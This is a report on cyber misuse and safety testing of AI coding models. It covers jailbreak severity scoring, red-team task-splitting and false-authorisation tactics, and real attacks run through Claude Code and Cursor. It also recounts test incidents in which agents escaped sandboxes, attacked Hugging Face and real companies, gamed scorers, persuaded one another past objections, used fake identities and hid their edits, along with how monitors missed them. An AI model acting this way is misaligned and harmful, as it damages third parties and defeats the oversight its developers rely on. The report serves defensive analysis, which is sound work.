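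On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply computing power for joint research.

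### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the Amazon jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
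| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Reviewers can raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

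Anthropic illustrates the first axis, capability gain, with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, disclosed in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high because the jailbreak gave an attacker something new and valuable. Its final level would also have depended on the other axes. The same jailbreak today would have zero capability gain because every scanner detects the flaw, so it would be rated CJS-0 even if it were public and worked on the first try.

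By this logic, the Amazon jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests were representative. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that produces this rating, but the rating is still reasonable, because shutting down one model protects nobody if attackers can do the same things with eight others. As with Meta's case for releasing Llama 3, though, such comparisons can miss a gradual rise in risk.

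The discoverability axis can also understate risk. If a criminal group finds a jailbreak through months of work and keeps it secret, the jailbreak gets a low score because few others could obtain it, even though the people most likely to use it already have it. Reviewers could raise the level only if they learned that the jailbreak existed.

### Fable 5.1 and the search for flaws in source code

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks them from searching compiled binaries, as Opus 5 does. This rule is much easier to apply than the earlier one about flaws that no other model could find, because a classifier can detect what kind of code the user has supplied. The change also helps attackers, since anyone can download the source code of Firefox or the Linux kernel, but Anthropic is betting that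 it will help defenders more.

Anthropic widened the safety margin again because the new model was more skilled at cyber tasks. It reports that the new model has fewer false blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Opus 5. Both can be true if the classifier has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

Despite its near-perfect score on the Firefox task, Mythos 5.1 is in the lower of Anthropic's two tiers of cyber risk. Models in that tier can help substantially with known methods of attack but depend on people to run a large operation. To be in the upper tier, a model must be able to run whole operations alone and develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic had not yet seen the second ability. It said Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to the upper tier, and chose stronger safeguards without waiting for it to get there.

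Defenders who needed more than Fable allowed could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, its counterpart to OpenAI's trusted access. In September the programme offered Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1. Companies with an Enterprise subscription could also use Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in their code and suggest repairs for a person to review. This is a promising way to share a dangerous capability, because companies get much of the defensive benefit without direct access to the model. However, it does not help a tester whose job is to break into a hospital's network with permission.

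### An attack divided between two models

Outside testers then tried to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards. Trajectory Labs produced the most informative results, spending about 74 hours and sending more than 6,500 requests. Its tasks required a working exploit for a published vulnerability. The testers never got one from Fable 5.1 alone, and requests that stated the real aim triggered the classifiers.

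The testers did better when they hid their aim. In 10 sessions, they broke the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as repairing a flaw, writing a test for the repair or explaining a type of vulnerability. Six sessions produced no exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained one with help from a second, weaker model. In three of those, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material that Fable had written for apparently innocent purposes. In the fourth, which targeted Log4Shell, Fable wrote some of the components in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them, while the second model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

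OpenAI had called this kind of task-splitting under-studied, and here it worked in four of 10 sessions. Anthropic says each success took a lot of manual work and applied only to its own task. It also expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's help. That may well be true for a flaw as famous as Log4Shell, but it is a prediction. Giving the weaker model the same four tasks by itself would test it.

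Two other firms had less success. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to request 200 pieces of harmful or dual-use information from Fable 5.1 and got useful answers to two of the dual-use requests. It also tested the model on 24 pieces of code with known flaws. Fable identified vulnerabilities and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, which the policy permits, but produced no working exploit.

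### Refusing malicious work in Claude Code

Anthropic also tests whether the model refuses malicious requests when the classifiers are off. Its test for Claude Code has 61 malicious prompts, including requests for malware and for software that secretly monitors people. Another 61 prompts are legitimate but sensitive, such as requests to test a website for vulnerabilities. The model has Claude Code's usual tools and instructions, and it answers every prompt 10 times.

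| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests helped |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

Anthropic publishes both columns, which allows the comparison that was missing from OpenAI's Codex cards. Opus 5 was the most helpful with legitimate work and also the most likely to help with malicious work. Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse about 59 of 610 malicious attempts. These could be six prompts that it answered almost every time, or many prompts that it answered occasionally. The difference matters because, in the second case, an attacker who is refused can ask again and may get an answer.

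A failure rate of nearly 10% would be alarming if refusals were the only protection. Classifiers add a second layer for Fable users, but they also block hacking and penetration testing, so the 98.4% figure overstates how much help those users will get with legitimate security work. It is closer to what a vetted Mythos user would see.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot check, a weakness that affects vetted users more. Someone who falsely says that a hospital has hired him to test its systems may therefore get further with Mythos 5.1. Applicant screening has to catch such people before they get access.

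### Are Fable 5.2's safeguards as strong?

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and the price fell by a fifth. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one model with two sets of safeguards, as before, and says that organisations can apply for Mythos through a recently expanded Cyber Verification Program.

In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing across Anthropic's own products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

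The fall in blocks helps programmers, but it cannot support the claim about robustness, because the number of blocks alone doesn't show whether the classifier improved or its margin narrowed. In the invented example above, going back from the wide margin to the narrow one also cuts total blocks by 60%, from 2,694 to 1,080, but it raises missed harmful requests from 6 to 20. A better classifier could cut blocks by the same amount without missing any more harmful requests.

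Fable 5.1 provides some indirect support, because Anthropic reduced false blocks in that earlier version without an obvious loss of protection. It blocked less defensive coding work than Fable 5, and the two were about equally hard for Anthropic's automated attacker to break. Direct support would require running the same harmful requests and the same attackers against Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

Even with equally strong safeguards, a successful jailbreak could now do more harm because it would reach a more capable model. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Pogorelec also quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches for vulnerabilities.

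## Attacks carried out with coding agents

In the tests described so far, the attackers were hired testers or automated programs. Investigations of real attacks can show whether those tests cover the right things. Two well-documented cases are a 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code and a series of ransomware attacks in 2026 that used Cursor, another company's coding tool, with an Anthropic model.

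### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

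The attackers built a program that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. One copy might scan a network while another checked whether a stolen password worked. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for security companies and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing. They developed little malware of their own and relied mostly on free tools that legitimate testers also use.

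The volume of activity eventually exposed the attackers. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations. It did not say when the campaign had started, so outsiders can't tell how long the cover story worked.

### How much of the work did Claude do?

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In its shorter summary of the case, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

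Anthropic based its estimate on the number, speed and pattern of requests. These are good evidence that nobody was typing the commands one by one, but the percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not explain how it measured a unit of work. Building the program that ran the attacks may have taken more skill than running thousands of scans. Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups may now be able to mount attacks like this. That may be true, but this case doesn't demonstrate it, because GTG-1002 was a well-resourced, professional group.

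At least one of the original figures was wrong. Anthropic first wrote in its summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Claude also made the attackers' work harder by overstating its results. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. Tangermann, in *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test*, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that these exaggerations made human review necessary. Capability tests can hide this weakness because a false claim of success in a capture-the-flag task just scores zero, while a real attacker has to spend time finding out that it is false.

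### Missing evidence

Many security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* describes these indicators as hard evidence that other defenders can use to look for signs of the same attack. CyberScoop reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of transparency and said that existing tools could do what Anthropic described. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value".

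The complaint about evidence is fair, because readers could not check the link to China, the number of victims or the 80–90% figure. Anthropic's basic claim that someone used Claude Code to break into organisations is still believable, since the company had its own records of the conversations. The complaint about familiar techniques is less convincing, because Anthropic stressed that the tools were ordinary and argued that what was new was a model operating them.

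Anthropic corrected the request rate, but BleepingComputer's requests for technical information went unanswered, according to a BleepingComputer article reposted by Digitpatrox. Anthropic's next major account of misuse, in September 2026, was more detailed. *AI for bioweapons?* (Mint, 2026) reports that it included samples of malicious code and prompts, and *AI in the Crosshairs* (Maier, 2026) reports that it gave indicators of compromise for each case. These details help defenders with the newer cases but don't make the GTG-1002 figures any easier to check.

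### The ransomware gang that used Cursor

Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI* reported in August 2026 that hackers had used Cursor's coding agent to help break into at least seven companies in April and May. The victims included a Belgian maker of cleaning products and a Scottish agency that vets helicopter landing sites.

Gambit Security discovered the attacks because a ransomware gang called Aur0ra had accidentally left a server open to the internet. The server held 28 chat sessions between the hackers and the agent. Gambit identified the model as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OODAloop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks* (2026) gives the exact label in the records, "claude-4.5-sonnet-thinking".

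The hackers told the agent that the break-ins were part of a simulation. It refused a few requests, but the hackers almost always got past a refusal by starting a new conversation and stressing that this was only a test. One log of the agent's reasoning contains the line "This is a test environment, so it is legal."

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026), which summarises Gambit's report, the hackers gave the agent passwords or an existing route into each company's network. The agent then explored the network and tried to gain more control over it. Most of its commands failed to achieve their aim at first. Some worked after several changes, and others never did.

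Eyal Sela, who leads threat intelligence at Gambit, thought the agent probably made the hackers 30% to 50% faster. This is an informed guess, because nobody could measure how long the attacks would have taken without it. Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins.

Estimates of the number of victims differ because investigators counted different things. Gambit found that the hackers had used the agent against ten organisations. CloudSEK (2026), another security company that examined the exposed files, counted more than 20 compromised organisations in nine countries between April and July. CloudSEK did not say how many of those attacks had involved AI (Satter, 2026, *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies*), so its figure may include break-ins carried out without it.

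### Who was responsible for the safeguards?

Anthropic developed the model, and Cursor's maker built the tool around it. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, after the attacks. It remains unclear which company was supposed to monitor the hackers' conversations. Reuters identified the model and the tool but did not report this, and Cursor, SpaceX and Anthropic did not respond to its requests for comment.

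Each company could still have done something the other could not. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, so it had the most influence over whether the model accepted the simulation story. A toolmaker usually controls the model's system instructions, what the agent may do and who has an account.

The hackers got past refusals by starting new conversations, which contained no trace of the earlier ones. An account record can show that a user was repeatedly refused and kept returning with the same request. Cursor was probably in the best position to keep such a record. Anthropic may have been unable to tell Cursor's users apart unless Cursor passed on an identifier for each of them. OpenAI now lets companies that build on its models pass on such identifiers.

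Anthropic supplies both the model and the tool in Claude Code. It detected GTG-1002 itself and could ban the accounts directly, whereas the public learned about the Cursor attacks from outside investigators. Two cases are too few to show that splitting responsibility between companies makes detection worse, but they illustrate the risk that the model supplier and the tool maker will each leave monitoring to the other. A contract could reduce this risk by specifying who checks for abuse, who suspends users and how quickly each company must warn the other.

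### Did the tests look for the right things?

GTG-1002's requests looked harmless one at a time, so a refusal test made up of single, openly malicious requests would have missed the main weakness the group exploited. Testers have since examined this weakness directly. Trajectory Labs, for example, split up the tasks it gave Fable 5.1.

Both groups also falsely claimed to have permission, a tactic Anthropic now tests for. The Cursor attacks suggest a further test, in which a user who gets a refusal opens a new conversation and repeats the same story more insistently. Anthropic's Claude Code test runs every prompt 10 times, which shows whether the model responds consistently but not whether a user can get it to comply by persisting.

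Capability tests often focus on exploiting vulnerabilities, especially unknown ones, but neither group relied much on that skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that the risk is greater across the whole course of an attack, where AI lets intruders work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. A model could therefore save a ransomware gang a lot of work even if it is far from being able to find flaws in a hardened browser.

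Tests in cyber ranges are closer to the real attacks. The UK AI Security Institute started Opus 5 inside the network, which is realistic for hackers like Aur0ra's, who already had a way in. But in a range without defenders, nobody can notice an agent's many failed commands.

### From an incident back to the builders

Once investigators understand an attack, the people who build the model and its safeguards can use the findings. Suppose investigators discover that someone is attacking a hospital by sending the model hundreds of small requests, claiming in each one that the hospital has authorised a test. The investigators can label those conversations as examples for a classifier. Testers can write new cases with the same pattern but different details, keeping some out of the training data, and trainers can teach the next model to recognise the pattern.

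They also need legitimate examples of the same pattern. Otherwise, the classifier may learn to block a real security company that scans many clients' networks and truthfully says it has permission.

The GTG-1002 campaign is a documented example of the first part of this process. Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers afterwards and used the attack pattern to inform its other technical defences and its policies on cyber harm. It also began developing a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. But Anthropic's report does not identify a later test case or a model trained on material from the campaign, so outsiders cannot trace the rest of the process.

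The link from an incident to a test is clearer at OpenAI. It modelled some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, although no human attacker directed that break-in. Within weeks, Anthropic also built a classifier against the jailbreak in Amazon's report, but that jailbreak came from researchers rather than criminals.

Learning from past attacks works best against attackers who repeat them. In Amazon's contest, the winning team's model did much worse against the newest attacks than against older ones. New training also doesn't protect older models that customers still use. About five months after Anthropic described GTG-1002's cover story, Aur0ra's hackers began using a similar one on Sonnet 4.5. It is unclear whether the improved classifiers covered Cursor's traffic, so this doesn't prove that they failed.

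### Misuse that nobody detects

Reports of misuse cover only attacks somebody noticed. A developer that stops 20 campaigns in a year may have caught nearly all of that year's campaigns or only a small share. The ones it catches are also likely to be the more conspicuous ones, such as GTG-1002, which sent a great many requests. A patient group could draw less attention by sending a few requests each day from several accounts.

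Developers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company says these are its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that hackers increasingly let AI carry out large parts of an attack while they oversee it. One group, whose methods resembled those of a known Russian hacking group, built a system that rewrote its malware whenever security software recognised it. The trend is plausible, but a selection of unusual cases can't show how common such attacks are. Even a complete list would be hard to interpret, since better detection can also increase the number of cases found.

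Anthropic found only one case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, an attempt to copy the model's abilities. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about nine weeks of the period. The safeguards may have stopped attackers, attackers may have seen little reason to switch from older models, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

A developer also sees very little of what people do with other companies' models. Anthropic suggested that GTG-1002's methods probably reflected how attackers use other leading models too, but it had data only on Claude. Nobody monitors an open-weight model that a criminal runs on his own machine. Outside investigators can fill some of these gaps, but Gambit could read Aur0ra's chats only because the gang left its server open by mistake.

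## Cyber tests that reached real systems in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI models broke into real organisations during tests of their cyber skills. Nobody had asked them to attack those organisations, whereas the hackers behind GTG-1002 and Aur0ra chose their victims. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Why a capability test can be dangerous

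To see the most a model can do, testers switch off its classifiers, give it hacking tools and let it keep trying for hours. A skilled model told to break into a fictional hospital will look for any route in, so the isolation around the test may be the only thing that protects real hospitals.

Developers also repeat these tests many thousands of times. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Claude had broken into real systems in six of them. The risk in any single run was small, but at that rate a developer should expect about four break-ins per 100,000 runs.

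### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models, with its usual classifiers switched off, on ExploitGym, the exploit-building test it later used on Astra. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant them to work separately.

However, the agents shared an internal service for installing software packages. They found previously unknown flaws in it that let them reach the internet, and they also used it to leave one another messages. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service. About 700 of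 them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol caused some.

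On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

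OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised them that they did not need to stop it. A week later, the agents overloaded the package service, causing an outage. Staff repaired and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with the outage had not understood the significance of the messages.

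### What were the agents after?

METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must exploit a particular vulnerability to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They began looking for a way to fool that check, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

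OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check. The agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had, so attacking Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' attempts to look up solutions online. The two accounts are compatible, since the agents did search for solutions, but METR's finding better explains why many of them continued after they had the flags. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits METR's finding, although the agents still took over the company's servers.

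Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents also influenced one another. One agent recognised that its instructions did not cover an attack on Hugging Face and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents read the board, concluded that the attack was wrong and refused to join. Testing agents one at a time would probably not reveal how easily one agent could persuade another to drop its objections.

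METR's conclusions are the best evidence available on the agents' aims, but its team spent only six days at OpenAI. The team relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it did not investigate the earlier incidents during training.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic reviewed its own tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and on 30 July it reported incidents at three organisations. All had happened in environments built by Irregular, which also tests OpenAI's models. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

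In the most harmful case, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four separate runs, Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company and attacked the real one instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later assessed that it had also deleted records. In all four runs, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

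Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where programmers get Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic at first presented this as a hopeful sign, but when it re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack.

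In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Irregular was also involved in test incidents at Meta and Google. A contractor that works for several developers can be valuable because it sees many models, but a mistake in its environments can affect all its clients.

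### The UK institute's tests on the live internet

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI wanted to test models under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs.

In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates come from one difficult exercise, so they don't show how either model would behave in ordinary use.

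In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still refused. Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

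AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reports that a private cybersecurity testing company also disclosed unsanctioned actions on the open internet.

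### Misconfiguration, the pursuit of a score and weak supervision

The three organisations' tests failed in different ways:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Problem with the tasks | Some may have been impossible | Agents could not reach some intended targets | Some prompts wrongly suggested there was no permitted solution |
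| Supervision | Monitors of agents' reasoning were not running | Mostly checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards | No live monitor designed for the test |
| Time before the tester noticed | Nine days from the first intrusion at Hugging Face | Up to about seven months | Three days |

Anthropic at first blamed misconfiguration more than the models. In July it argued that Claude had, perhaps reasonably, mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. It later withdrew much of this explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

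Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, combined with recklessness. Its follow-up experiments on Mythos 5 support this change of view. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the PyPI transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but continued attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When separate copies of the model were given the same evidence without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

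The incidents also made Anthropic less confident about its models in general. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

Training may have made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its internal research model and found that complex cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems increased over time. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, which would have encouraged more of it.

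To test the idea, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the resulting model was willing to break out of a simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but it does not show that cheating caused Anthropic's own incidents. The company found no single origin for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5.

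Better task design would help but probably would not be enough. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went outside the test even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

Weak supervision let the agents continue for so long. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic began looking for problems only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair for the period before Anthropic's review, because the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

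Misconfiguration is the weakest explanation of the Hugging Face attack, because the agents broke through the isolation. It explains how Claude reached real companies in Anthropic's incidents, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking one after recognising that it was real.

### What the organisations changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned training run. It put high-risk work in stronger isolation, with tighter limits on what the agents could reach. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of their reasoning in all training and tests that give them tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes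 that it was a false alarm.

Anthropic stopped all cyber tests on 23 July and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It built a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test or reach the internet unexpectedly. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now agree to practices that include sealing the environment by default, checking it before each test, confirming that the task has a solution and monitoring the run live.

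In April, before any of these disclosures, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It later acknowledged that it had overlooked tests of its models in this effort, especially tests run by outside companies. Developers may have thought of tests only as a way to find danger, without considering that a test could cause harm.

AISI now requires a specific justification for giving agents internet access. It is also adding finer control over which parts of a network they can reach, live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

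Both companies had begun to lift their pauses by late August 2026. Anthropic had resumed internal and external cyber tests and most of its reinforcement learning by 31 August, though some high-risk training environments still needed review or a better classifier. OpenAI was slowly resuming some research by 26 August, but its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### Can a test be both realistic and safe?

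Leaving the safeguards on would have prevented much of the damage, but it could have made a dangerous model look harmless. A test without internet access can also understate a model's skill, because real attackers can look up documentation and download tools.

Still, testers can remove some safeguards and keep others. To measure exploit-building, they have to turn off a classifier that blocks exploits, but they can keep a monitor that ends the run when an agent attacks an outside company, because that attack is not part of the skill being measured. OpenAI found that adding the software and standing instructions from its public products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. Testers who keep such instructions would need to check that the instructions don't also lower scores on the intended task.

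Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the same behaviour, and they act before the harm is done.

Replacing the internet with a realistic copy would protect real companies if the isolation held, but it could also make it harder for models to recognise a real target. Anthropic's internal research model examined the real internet for a long time and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Anthropic now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, whereas the statement is false and gives the model a reason to think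 that whatever it reaches is simulated.

Newer models seem to break the rules less often. In a simulated task modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In November, Pogorelec reported less sandbox-breaking behaviour in Mythos 5.2, which used out-of-bounds credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

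That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often that it was being tested, so some of its restraint may depend on that suspicion. In the PyPI incident, by contrast, Mythos 5 used its belief that nothing was real to justify the attack. It is therefore hard to predict from the 3.1% figure how Mythos 5.2 would treat a real company it reached by accident.

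## Who tests, who decides and who checks

The company that builds a coding model usually also chooses most of the tests for cyber misuse, interprets the results and decides whether to sell the model. In two cases, the company that commissioned the tests also had to notice that something was wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff let an ExploitGym run continue after a security alert in June 2026, and Anthropic searched its own tests for break-ins only after a competitor had disclosed some.

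### Who has the final say

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can halt a release under terms that accompanied OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

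Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Before going ahead, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 refers to internal governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council. Meta's framework from the same month describes a leadership team that can approve a model, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards.

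All four companies make the decision internally. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive takes part in it and is also responsible for the company's revenue.

Finding out who does the work that leads up to the decision is much harder. The people who built Codex in 2021 and those who examined it for misuse co-wrote the same paper, so at least that overlap was visible. OpenAI's later system cards mention policy experts who assembled the malware test and an in-house expert who judged the difficulty of hacking puzzles. An outsider can't tell from the cards whether any of these experts report to the managers of the Codex product, which matters if a bad result would delay a launch.

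### Each company's own threshold

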